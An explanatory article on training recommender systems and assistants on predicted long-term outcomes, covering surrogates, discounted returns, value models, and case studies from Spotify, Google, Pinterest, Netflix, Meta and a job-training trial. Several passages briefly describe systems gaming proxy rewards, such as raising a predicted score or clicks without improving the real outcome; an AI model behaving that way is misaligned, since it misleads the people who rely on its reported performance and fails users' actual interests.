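# Training deployed systems on predictions of long-term outcomes

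## Why systems learn from predicted outcomes

Many systems choose actions long before anyone can tell whether the choices were good. For example, a podcast app might suggest a show at the top of a listener's home screen. The app records within a minute whether the listener pressed play, but the company cares more about whether the listener still plays the show two months later. To avoid the wait, developers often use data from past listeners to learn how their first days with a show relate to their later listening. They then predict the later result for the current listener and train the system on that prediction. Much of the published experience with this method comes from recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, songs or products each user sees. AI assistants that give advice pose a similar problem, because the results of advice about a diet or a debt appear long after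 the conversation ends.

The long-term outcome is the late result that the designer wants to improve. A proxy is any early measurement that carries information about that outcome, such as the number of episodes a listener finishes in the first week. A surrogate is a proxy, or a combination of proxies, that designers use in place of the long-term outcome.

### Delay, noise and credit

Besides slowing learning, the delay leaves a system without outcome data on its newest items. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the audio service Spotify, where one measure of a recommendation's success is the user's engagement over the next 60 days. A recommender trained only on complete 60-day records would have no 60-day data on a show released last week. It would keep making recommendations without having learned about the new shows, which are the ones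 it most needs to learn about.

Long-term outcomes are also noisy. People listen more or less for reasons that have nothing to do with the app, such as a new commute, a holiday or a baby. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, report that even large and lasting changes to recommendations often have effects too small to distinguish from natural variation, even in big experiments. One recommendation is a tiny part of a user's two months of listening, and they compare measuring its effect to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health.

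The remaining difficulty is deciding which of a listener's encounters with a show deserves credit for the outcome. A listener who still plays the show after 60 days may have first seen it on the home screen, seen it again in a search result and then heard it in a playlist. This is an old problem in AI. *Samuel's Checkers Program*, a short account of an early game-playing program, describes how hard it is to tell which moves were responsible for a win. Maystre and colleagues add that suggesting a podcast for the first time may be worthwhile only if later suggestions bring it back.

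Waiting two months for the true result delays learning and doesn't reduce the noise or solve the credit problem. Training on an early proxy removes most of the delay and makes the noise easier to handle, but the proxy may favour the wrong choice. At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues found that the shows a user is most likely to try are often not the ones the user is most likely to stick with. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of listeners try a celebrity interview show when the app suggests it, and those who try it come back on an average of 2 more days over two months. Only 15% try a history series, but they come back on an average of 15 more days. Training on whether listeners press play favours the interview show by two to one. Counting the first day, however, suggesting the interview show yields an average of 0.30 × (1 + 2) = 0.9 listening days, and suggesting the history series yields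 0.15 × (1 + 15) = 2.4.

Most long-term outcomes become more predictable day by day, so a system can improve its predictions without waiting for the final outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this progressive feedback. A customer's first purchases help predict their total spending, and each day without a reply to a marketing message lowers the chance that a reply will ever come. If a listener plays the history series on five of the first seven days, the company already has a good deal of evidence about the outcome at day 60.

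### Rewards, values and policies

The standard vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In the introduction to their 2018 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the field's two most important distinguishing features. The state s is the information the system has about its situation, such as the listener's history and the time of day. The policy π is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The reward R is a single number that follows an action and defines the goal. For the podcast app, R could be 1 for each day the listener plays the suggested show and 0 for every other day.

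Rewards arrive in a stream, and the return adds them up. Sutton and Barto, in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the discounted return from time t as

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ at 0.9 per day, a listening day two months off carries about one five-hundredth of the weight of one tomorrow; at 0.99 it carries a little over half. This innocent-looking number decides whether a system is long-term at all. Maystre and colleagues note that two earlier recommenders used 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation period, which means that in effect they optimised only a short run of recommendations.

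The value function v(s) is the return that the system can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there on. The Q-function asks the same about a state and an action together:

Q(s, a) = expected G, given state s, action a now, and policy π afterwards.

In the invented example, with no discounting, the Q-values of the two shows are 0.9 and 2.4. The phrase "policy π afterwards" accounts for repeated suggestions. The history series has a Q-value of 2.4 under the app's current policy, and that figure would change if the app stopped resurfacing shows. Comparing Q-values is also one answer to the credit question, because the difference between them is how much a single choice adds when the same policy makes every later choice.

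Nobody observes a Q-value directly, so the system has to estimate it, and a learned estimate of this kind is a long-term value model. Such a model can learn before the final result is in. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, uses the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%. The conventional method waits for Saturday and then corrects every forecast of the week against the weather. A temporal-difference method raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's comes in. In the simplest case, with no reward along the way, the rule is

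V(now) ← V(now) + α[V(next) − V(now)]

where α is a small step size.

A prediction can be a better training signal than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which long experience shows that a certain position leads to a loss nine times in ten. Suppose a new position leads to that bad one, but the player happens to win. If the program corrects against the final result, it marks the new position as a winner on the basis of one game. If it corrects against the next prediction, it marks the new position as bad, which is very probably right, because the prediction draws on many games while a single result depends heavily on luck. This works only if the nine-in-ten estimate is sound, since an error in it would spread back to earlier positions in the same way.

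Many deployed recommenders use a simpler set-up, the contextual bandit. The system observes a context x, picks an action a and receives a reward, and the set-up assumes that the action does not affect the next context. The best policy therefore picks the action with the highest expected reward, E[R | x, a]. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of placing advertisements, where an advertisement's relevance depends on the page around it and the reward is a click. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), such problems are so common online that most applications do not use the term "contextual bandit". Full reinforcement learning allows actions to affect the next context, as when today's suggestion changes what a listener knows and likes tomorrow.

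A bandit can still optimize for long-term outcomes. Zhang and colleagues use a bandit with 60-day engagement as its reward, but their model doesn't account for how one suggestion changes the effect of later ones.

The training of language models uses yet another learned predictor. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b for prompt x is

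1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

where r is the score. Further training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) studies learning from preferences as a contextual bandit, with an immediate reward that depends only on the state and the action. In that picture the person's life after reading the answer does not appear. The reward model predicts a judgement, and how well the judgement tracks the person's later good is a separate matter.

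A system rewarded for a predicted outcome may learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, never for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. A value function can also rate captured pieces highly, but learning from lost games lowers that rating. A surrogate reward, which designers build from surrogates and give to the system during training, is not corrected unless someone collects the long-term outcomes and compares them with the predictions.

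### Experiments that end too soon

Companies judge a change to a policy with an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to versions of a product. Since chance alone decides who gets the new version, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of the change:

effect = mean outcome (new version) − mean outcome (old version).

Platforms need surrogates because few tests run long enough to measure six-month effects directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, puts the typical length at 3 days to 3 months. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, so they cannot run each one for six months. The paper's standard case is a company that has seven days of clicks, likes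 and return visits and wants to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect daily active users in six months. It adds that a similar problem may exist for chatbots when companies change the model or its standing instructions.

### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

It is tempting to accept any proxy that correlates well with the outcome. The proper condition is stricter: given the surrogate, the action tells you nothing more about the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it for a treatment W, an outcome Y, surrogates S and background facts X known beforehand. In terms of probabilities,

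P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X).

Suppose two listeners with the same history each play three episodes of a show in the first week, but only one of them saw it on the home screen. If both are equally likely to be listening in two months, the episode count works as a surrogate. But if the app starts the next episode automatically for everyone who sees the home-screen suggestion, three plays from such a listener are weaker evidence of future listening, and anyone who knew about the automatic start would lower the forecast. The condition then fails because the action, here the home-screen suggestion, helps predict the outcome even when the surrogate is known.

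*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the condition combines two separate requirements. First, the whole effect of the action must pass through the surrogates. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings through skills that test scores do not fully capture. Second, there must be no confounding, meaning no unrecorded cause that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Free time could be such a cause, since people who have plenty of it listen more this week and more in two months, whatever the app does. Combining many proxies into one prediction, the surrogate index, makes the first requirement easier to meet but does not by itself ensure the second.

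Athey and colleagues note that the surrogacy condition has no testable implications when one dataset records actions and surrogates and another records surrogates and outcomes. Data usually come in this form, so a failure of the condition can't be detected. Testing it requires observing the action, surrogate and long-term outcome for the same people.

Reinforcement learning rests on a close relative of this condition. A state has the Markov property if the present is enough to predict the future:

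P(next state | state and action now, everything earlier) = P(next state | state and action now).

The same reasoning applies one day later. Today's suggestion changes tomorrow's state, and once tomorrow's state is known, today's suggestion adds nothing to a forecast of the rewards from then on. Tomorrow's state is then a surrogate for everything that follows. Maystre and colleagues draw this parallel and warn that a state containing the user's entire history meets the condition trivially. The assumption becomes powerful, and risky, when the designer discards part of that history, for example by assuming that a show found through a home-screen suggestion leads to the same later listening as one found through search.

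Medicine used substitutes for long-term outcomes before recommender systems existed. Trials that count deaths take years, so researchers measured tumour size or blood pressure instead. In April 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* to reserve the word "surrogate" for a measurement that captures any relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint. A later guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the Prentice criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Learned value functions go back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, which he submitted in May 1989, and he tells the story in *Turing Award 2025*.

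### The order of the work

A builder who wants to train on predicted outcomes faces a series of decisions, and each one narrows the next.

1. Which long-term outcome should improve, and over what period? Listening days in two months and the listener's own satisfaction are different targets.
2. Which early signals will stand for it? They have to arrive soon and carry the effect of the action.
3. What data will the predictor learn from? Logs of ordinary use are plentiful but full of confounding, while long experiments are cleaner and scarce.
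4. Where does the prediction enter training, as a surrogate reward or as a value estimate, and how far should the system rely on it before any outcomes have arrived?
5. Which users will the company follow for long enough to check the predictions?
6. What would count as a sign of failure? A policy that trains hard on a prediction can steer users into situations that the predictor's data never contained, so a predictor that was accurate at launch may not stay accurate.

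## Choosing the long-term outcome and the early signals that stand for it

Logs don't record whether an app serves someone better than it did last year, so a team has to pick something it can count. Recommender teams often count return visits. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, treat good long-term user experience as an open research question and study one part of it, how often people come back to the platform. Return visits are convenient to measure, but people may well return to a product that does them no good.

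"Return visits" is still too vague to train on. The team has to decide how many visits, over what period and by whom. One extra active day a month for everybody is a different outcome from a small group of occasional users becoming regulars, and the two may call for different recommendations. The Google and Pinterest studies below both use the second kind of outcome. Netflix sells subscriptions and wants members to stay, but *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang et al., 2024) finds retention impractical to optimise on its own. One obvious obstacle is the credit problem.

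### What an early signal has to do

Suppose the podcast app's team wants people who open the app once a week to open it most days by summer. The team could reward pressing play, the number of episodes finished this week, the variety of shows, or returning the next day.

A usable signal has to respond to a single recommendation and appear within the session or a few weeks at most. Pressing play meets both requirements but can favour the wrong choice, as with the celebrity interview show, so teams tend to look at behaviour over a session or a fortnight instead.

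Finally, the signal should predict change among users who start alike. Heavy users play, search and rate more, and they will also visit more in July, so almost any count of activity will correlate with later visits across the whole user base. That correlation mostly shows who was already a heavy user. Comparing only people who now open the app once a week is more useful, because any signal that still predicts which of them will become regulars must contain information beyond how often they visit now.

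The easiest candidate to find is the outcome itself, measured over a shorter period, which Sigerson and colleagues call an autosurrogate. For example, the effect of a change on active days this week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, can stand for its effect on active days in six months. Because this signal needs no search through the logs, a more complex one should outperform it to be worth using. However, it is a weak reward for individual recommendations, because one recommendation hardly changes the number of active days in a week.

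### Google's study of occasional visitors

The Google team divided 20 weeks of logs from a platform with billions of users into ten two-week blocks. They picked out 2 million users who visited infrequently at the start and looked at how often those users visited at the end. Infrequent users visited on fewer than a certain number of days per block, and frequent users visited on more than a second, higher number of days, in each case for at least two blocks. The company did not disclose either number.

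About 2.3% of the 2 million people, or some 46,000, became frequent visitors. When the team extended the period to 40 weeks, the median transition took 14 weeks and the average a little over 15. Some people changed within a month, while others alternated between visiting more and less often for much longer before they settled. If a recommender were trained directly on this outcome, nearly 98% of its labels would be "no", whatever it had recommended.

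So the team measured what people did in the meantime. The candidate early signals included the variety of topics a person consumed, how often they went back to the same item, the share of items they consumed at length, the share of topics they kept returning to, and the time between visits to the home page, the search page and individual item pages. Software had sorted the catalogue into 10,000 topics based on which items the same people consumed one after another.

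The main measure of variety was entropy,

D = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a person's consumption that falls in topic i. Entropy is zero when everything comes from one topic. It is about 0.69 for an even split between two topics and 1.61 for an even split among five.

People who were becoming frequent visitors consumed more topics, and the entropy of their consumption rose. But entropy adjusted for the number of topics fell, which means their consumption became more lopsided. The share of topics they returned to repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9%. They seem to have tried more things and settled on a few favourites.

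To choose among the candidates, the team trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 200). It used measurements from only the first four weeks to predict who would be a frequent visitor at the end of the five months. On people it had not seen in training, it reached an AUC of 0.691. AUC is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who became a frequent visitor than to a randomly chosen person who did not. The model therefore ranked about seven in ten such pairs correctly. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

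Wang and colleagues call that result impressive for a forecast five months out among people who started at a similar visiting frequency. But part of the result came from remaining differences in activity within the group. When the team split the users into six bands by how many items they had consumed in the first two weeks, the AUC within the bands was only 0.57 to 0.63. Scores that low are no use for forecasting what one person will do, but they may still be good enough for ranking signals, which was the purpose here.

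Two signals did well in every band: the average time between home page visits, and entropy or its recent change. The team chose these as surrogates, reasoning that a signal that matters across many different groups of users is more likely to cause later visits. This is somewhat reassuring, but a confounder such as spare time could affect the results in all six bands.

### Two surrogate rewards and their live tests

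The recommender in the live tests learned by reinforcement learning, and the team changed only its reward. For topic variety the new reward was

R = R₀ × exp[m(D_after − D_before)]

Here R₀ is the reward the system would otherwise have received, and the two entropies are computed over the same two weeks of consumption, with and without the new item. The factor m sets the strength, and the team found that m = 5 worked well without much tuning. Both rewards are zero for an item the user ignores.

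Suppose every video has one topic, and a viewer has watched six cooking videos and two football videos in the past two weeks. The entropy is 0.562. If the viewer then watches a gardening video, the entropy rises to 0.849, and the multiplier is exp(5 × 0.287), or about 4.2. If the viewer watches a seventh cooking video instead, the entropy falls to 0.530, and the multiplier is about 0.85. If the two videos had equal original rewards, the gardening video's reward after multiplication is almost five times the cooking video's.

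As a side effect, the formula pushes light users toward new topics much more strongly than it pushes heavy users. For a heavy user with 60 cooking videos and 20 football videos, one gardening video raises the entropy by only 0.06, which gives a multiplier of 1.35. A team that wants to turn occasional visitors into regulars may welcome this, but it follows from how entropy is calculated rather than from any finding about light users.

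The second surrogate reward was

R = R₀ × (1 + c × I)

where I is 1 if the user consumes the item and then, within a set time, comes back to the home page and consumes something at length. Otherwise I is 0. The team tried 5, 10 and 20 for c, and 10 performed best, so a quick return makes an item worth eleven times its original reward. The credit problem is still there. Someone who opens the home page every morning out of habit earns the bonus for nearly everything they watched the night before.

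The team ran each reward in live A/B tests against the unchanged recommender. The variety reward significantly raised a general measure of enjoyment and a measure of visiting, and both gains grew during the test. People also consumed content on more topics. The home page reward raised home page visits, satisfied consumption and visiting frequency. The increase in visiting frequency came mostly from people who had visited little before the test.

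Some of these results show only that the system learned what the team rewarded. A reward for home page visits, for example, should produce more home page visits. The evidence on the long-term outcome itself is weaker, because the variety test measured long-term visiting with what the team called a "proxy metric", and so checked one proxy against another. Neither test reported how many occasional visitors had become regulars five months later, the outcome the team had used to pick the signals.

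### Pinterest looks at single days and sessions

Four years later, Pinterest used much the same method with finer measurements. The service shows its users images and videos called pins, which they can open, save or download. Opening a pin brings up related pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for a signal. It should correlate with later visits and not just with today's activity, be observable during the session or soon after, and still improve the prediction when the model already uses the other signals.

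They took people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the past two weeks, and used what those people did on a single day to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of them did become that active. The team built around a thousand candidate signals from 174 basic measurements. A random forest trained on hundreds of thousands of such days reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, which is close to Google's figure, though the target here was only two weeks away.

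The most useful step was correcting for how many pins people had seen. Someone who scrolls through more pins will click on more of them, so the team divided each count by the number of pins shown and subtracted the person's usual rate. For example, a user who normally clicks on 4 of every 100 pins might scroll past 300 today and click on 9. The number of clicks has gone up, but the rate has fallen to 3 in 100, so the corrected signal is −0.01.

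Several signals changed sign after this correction. Clicks and light contact with many categories were associated with a higher chance of becoming a regular user when the team ranked each day against the user's own history, but with a lower chance when measured relative to the number of pins shown. Saves, movement from pin to pin, and deep engagement with varied content stayed positive under both methods.

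Pinterest's data suggest that variety can be a good or a bad sign depending on how deep the engagement goes, which Google's entropy signal does not measure on its own. The Google team had also pointed out that entropy tends to grow with how much a person consumes, and it split users by activity partly for that reason. The Pinterest team doubts that some of Google's other signals, such as time spent on an item and repeat viewing, would suit its product. Those signals mean less where people come for visual ideas, and a save or a download means more. A related signal is whether people go back to what they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that a method built on such revisits improved retention in an online experiment with 24 million users.

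Pinterest also found that deeper actions were associated with longer sessions, and longer sessions with faster returns. A user who has just opened and saved a pin on the home feed views another 7.8 screens of the feed on average, compared with 4.45 for a user who is only on the home feed. After sessions longer than 20 minutes, the median user came back about 2.7 hours sooner than after shorter ones. Pinterest acknowledges that these findings are observational, so confounding could account for them.

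The team built three kinds of surrogate reward from the surviving signals. The first credits a pin with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the session, discounted at each further step. If the discount factor is 0.8 and every action counts as 1, a save at the first step and a download at the fourth give 1 + 0.8³ ≈ 1.51. The second penalizes pins that people open and quickly abandon. The third rewards engagement with a pin unlike any of the user's established interests.

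The tests on the home feed used 1.5% of traffic and ran for three to four weeks. A session is successful if it includes at least one meaningful action, such as a save, a search or a click through to a website. Core users are roughly the more regular users.

| Surrogate reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
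| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned pins | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The reward for deeper sessions also raised weekly active users, a measure closer to the outcome the company wants, by 0.1%. The same kind of reward later raised the main measures for search, related pins and notifications by 0.14% to 0.25%. All of these gains are statistically significant, and gains this small are normal on a mature platform.

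A signal can pass every offline test and still work badly for some users, as the first penalty for abandoned pins did. It counted any pin that a user closed within one second and did not follow with a save or similar action. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but when the team measured for longer, visits and engagement were falling among non-core users, and part of the home feed's gain had been taken from other parts of the app. The team then found in the logs that the chance of a later save or click climbs steeply once a look lasts about a second for core users, but about half a second for the others. The penalty had therefore been penalizing pins that interested non-core users. With new weights and separate thresholds of 1 second for core users and 0.5 seconds for the others, the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups.

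### Netflix tunes its reward by trial

Netflix relies more on repeated trial than on finding the right signal in advance. Pan and colleagues, in an August 2024 post on Netflix's technology blog, call this practice reward engineering. In each round, the team forms a hypothesis about what satisfied members do, builds it into a new proxy reward, trains a new policy on that reward and runs an A/B test.

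The reward depends on what a member did with a title, for instance whether they played it, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. The simplest version is 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues regard this as a strong baseline, but one that promotes clickbait if a system over-optimizes for it. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a richer scale: a series a member watches in one night scores higher than a film they watch for ten minutes, and a title they abandon scores below zero.

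Some of this feedback comes late or never. A member may start a show today and finish it in three weeks, and plenty of people finish a show without rating it. Netflix trains a separate model to predict the missing completions and ratings from what the member has done so far, then computes the reward from observed and predicted feedback together. Pan and colleagues accept that the reward still depends only on early behaviour, since the predictions do, but they argue that people find it much easier to reason about a simple rule for thumbs-up than about a complicated function of early viewing patterns. The predictions can also correct for some members rating more readily than others.

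The cycle matters because Netflix often finds that a new model predicts the proxy reward more accurately on past data but brings no gain, or even a loss, in the A/B test. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a reward that is not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction, and they adjust the reward until the more accurate model also does better with members.

A reward tuned for one model may not fit the model that replaces it. Netflix's GenPage composes the whole home page with a single model and uses a reward system tuned through earlier A/B tests. In a 14-day test, its best version raised the company's core engagement measure by 0.24%, one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. It also changed the mix of titles on the page, such as the balance between new and established titles and between series and films, an effect Netflix had not sought. Wang and colleagues suspect that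 the new model personalises more sharply and so exposes parts of the old system, including the reward, that no longer fit.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes another Netflix ranker, built on a language model. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with long-term outcomes, such as members returning or exploring more of the catalogue. These estimates, combined with other business goals, determine how much each past interaction counts in training. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the system improved the core measure by 0.006%. The test compared whole systems, so it can't show how much the reward contributed.

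### Asking people whether they will come back

These signals are all inferred from behaviour, but a team can also ask users directly. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users right after a recommended video how likely they were, on a five-point scale, to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Between December 2024 and January 2025, the company collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. It asked other users whether the video had matched their interests, or whether it had been worth their time.

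Bakhshi and colleagues then tested whether the answers helped to predict who would return the next day. Their baseline model already used four weeks of each person's history and that day's activity. Adding the answer to the question about returning raised the AUC from 0.830 to 0.860, and from 0.630 to 0.700 among people with little history, for whom behavioural data are weakest. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference. This is a surprisingly strong signal for this field from one answer about one video, but the answer may also reflect a person's general liking for the platform, which the choice of video would not change.

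Since Meta can't question everyone about every video, it trained a second model to guess the answer. That model learned to tell "likely" and "very likely" from "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and left out the neutral answers because they made it less accurate. Its guess p then adjusts the ranking:

final score = base score + α if p > 0.76

final score = base score − β(0.38 − p) if p < 0.38

Videos between the two thresholds keep their base score. Meta chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the boosted videos would have received a positive answer. It accepted 60% precision for the lower threshold.

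In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%), likes rose by 0.169%, and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed more, with reports of bad content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. So the clearest benefit was that people saw less of what they disliked. The effect on return visits, which the question was meant to capture, was barely distinguishable from zero.

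A likely reason is that the production system doesn't have people's actual survey replies, which produced the offline gains. Those replies shared little information with likes, watch time and other behaviour, yet the ranking model has to predict them largely from such behaviour and from facts about the video. The predictions therefore lose the information that behaviour can't reveal, which is what made the survey worth running.

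### Behaviour or answers

Behavioural signals cover far more interactions than surveys do. Li and colleagues count hundreds of billions of interactions in Netflix's data, while Meta gathered its 63,708 survey answers over two months. Surveys therefore nearly always need a model to predict the missing answers. Google researchers had already found this with a satisfaction survey described in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Xu, Badam and colleagues, 2021).

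Logs accumulate anyway, but turning them into a new reward takes engineering work. At Pinterest, a new variant once took about three weeks to reach an experiment, and the company had to rebuild its data pipeline to cut that to two days. A survey question takes little engineering, but answering it tries people's patience. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes how the team behind POPROX, a news recommendation research platform that relies on unpaid volunteers, has to balance the data it wants against its users' time.

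Behavioural and survey signals are both biased. Behavioural data over-represents heavy users and whatever the old system showed, and a click looks the same whether the person was delighted or misled. Surveys include only people willing to answer. Meta showed its question at random, after skipped videos as well as watched ones, and weighted the replies so that respondents resembled other users in age, region and activity. Weighting can't correct for traits the company doesn't record, such as a person's mood or patience with pop-ups. People can also be wrong about what they will do in the future.

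Surveys can measure things that logs don't record. POPROX, for instance, uses surveys to measure whether a recommender helps people understand and develop their interests. But a survey question has to pass the same screening as any other signal. Meta's question about whether a video was worth the viewer's time is arguably closer to the viewer's own good than a question about coming back. It didn't improve a forecast of next-day visits, though, so a team that keeps only the signals that predict return visits would drop it.

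## Fitting the predictor from logs or from experiments

A team that has picked its signals still needs to decide how much weight to give each one in the prediction. Suppose a new feature in the podcast app raises the average number of sessions in a person's first week by half a session. The feature's value depends on how many active days an extra early session adds six months later. The team can estimate that number by comparing past users who had many early sessions with past users who had few. It can also check whether the changes that raised early sessions in past experiments later raised active days. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same app.

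### The surrogate index, step by step

Athey and colleagues designed the surrogate index for companies and governments that have no single dataset with all the variables they need. The old data contain the background facts X, the proxies S and the long-term outcome Y, but not the treatment W that each person received. The data from the new experiment include W, X and S, but Y won't be known for months. The method combines the two datasets in three steps.

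1. In the old data, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the proxies and background facts: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Apply the model to every user in the new experiment, which gives each of them a predicted outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction for users on the old version from the average for users on the new one.

With a linear model there is a shortcut:

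predicted long-term effect = β₁ × (effect on proxy 1) + β₂ × (effect on proxy 2) + …

The effects come from the new experiment and the β's come from the old data, so a team no longer has to argue about whether clicks matter more than return visits.

The answer is correct under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, applies only to the new experiment. Among users with the same background facts, who gets the new version must be unrelated to how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this. Letting users opt in to the new version would violate it, because the keenest users would opt in first.

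The second assumption is the surrogacy condition, which can fail if the proxy is bypassed or if a cause such as free time is unrecorded. Free time falls under this assumption rather than the first, even though people call it a confounder, because randomising the new experiment does not remove its influence from the old data.

Comparability, the third assumption, requires the relation between proxies and outcome to be the same in the old data and the new experiment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G marks the dataset a user comes from. Once you know the proxies S and background facts X, knowing the dataset doesn't help predict the outcome Y. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If the old data come from informative advertisements, people who clicked were often interested and went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from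 people with no interest in the product, so the old relation predicts too many sales. Adding time spent on the website as a second proxy should reduce the error.

If the predictor has the wrong relation between the proxies and the long-term outcome, its forecast error depends on how far the feature moves the proxies. In the linear case with one proxy, the forecast error is the error in the slope β multiplied by the feature's effect on the proxy. The forecast is roughly right for a feature that barely changes early sessions, even if β is wrong, and the errors are largest for the features that look most successful.

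These assumptions are harder to satisfy for product changes because, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out, companies intend new features, designs and recommendation algorithms to stay in place for a long time after launch. A new recommender will still be choosing people's podcasts in month four, and proxies measured in week one can't capture all of that later influence. The paper instead models the long-term effect as a function of user attributes, short-term metrics and the treatment itself.

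The old data may also include sequences of treatments. If a company gives extra support to customers who show early growth, the index attributes revenue produced by the later support to the early growth. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* proposes a "dynamic adjusted" index for this problem.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tried the method on an experiment whose long-term results they already had. In the late 1980s the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. The trial included 5,445 people in Riverside county, with data on them for nine years, or 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside. They used records of 13,725 people from three other counties as the old data, ignoring which of them had been in the programme.

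The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares two ways of estimating that figure early. The simple estimate is the effect on employment so far.

| Quarters of data | Simple estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

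The programme's effect was strong at first and then faded, so the simple estimate was nearly double the true effect after a year and a half. By then the surrogate index was almost exactly right, putting the effect on earnings at $239 a quarter against a true $249. The index did badly with only one quarter of data, probably because one quarter captures too little of how the programme changes a person's working life.

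This is a good result, with some qualifications. The six quarters of proxies make up a sixth of the outcome, which is an average over all 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions because they had the true outcomes. With six quarters of proxies, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. The comparability test did fail, by a small but statistically clear margin, though the forecast was still close.

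The estimate also depended mostly on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. With that assumption, the standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the estimate from the full nine years. The index is so precise because it leaves out every later change in employment that the proxies don't predict. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such narrow margins of error don't account for possible confounding, and that a precise forecast which later proves wrong can destroy a team's trust in the method.

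The method has also done well with customer revenue. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. The paper also compared a policy trained on the index with one trained on short-term revenue, and the short-term policy did not detectably beat the status quo.

### How logs overstate a signal

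The podcast app is a harder case, because free time affects nearly everything people do on it. Suppose one extra early session causes 0.1 extra active days in month six. Half the listeners have plenty of free time. They average two more early sessions than the busy half, and would average 1.2 more active days in month six even with the same number of early sessions. Within each half, the number of early sessions has a variance of 1.

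If the app doesn't record free time, a regression on its logs gives

slope = 0.1 + 1.2 × Cov(free time, sessions) / Var(sessions)

= 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.4,

where free time is 1 for people who have plenty and 0 for the rest. The team now runs a randomised test of the new feature and finds that it adds 0.5 early sessions. The surrogate index credits the feature with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 extra active days. The real gain is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

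The test correctly showed that the feature adds half a session. The error is in the slope, so a larger test would make the answer more precise without correcting it.

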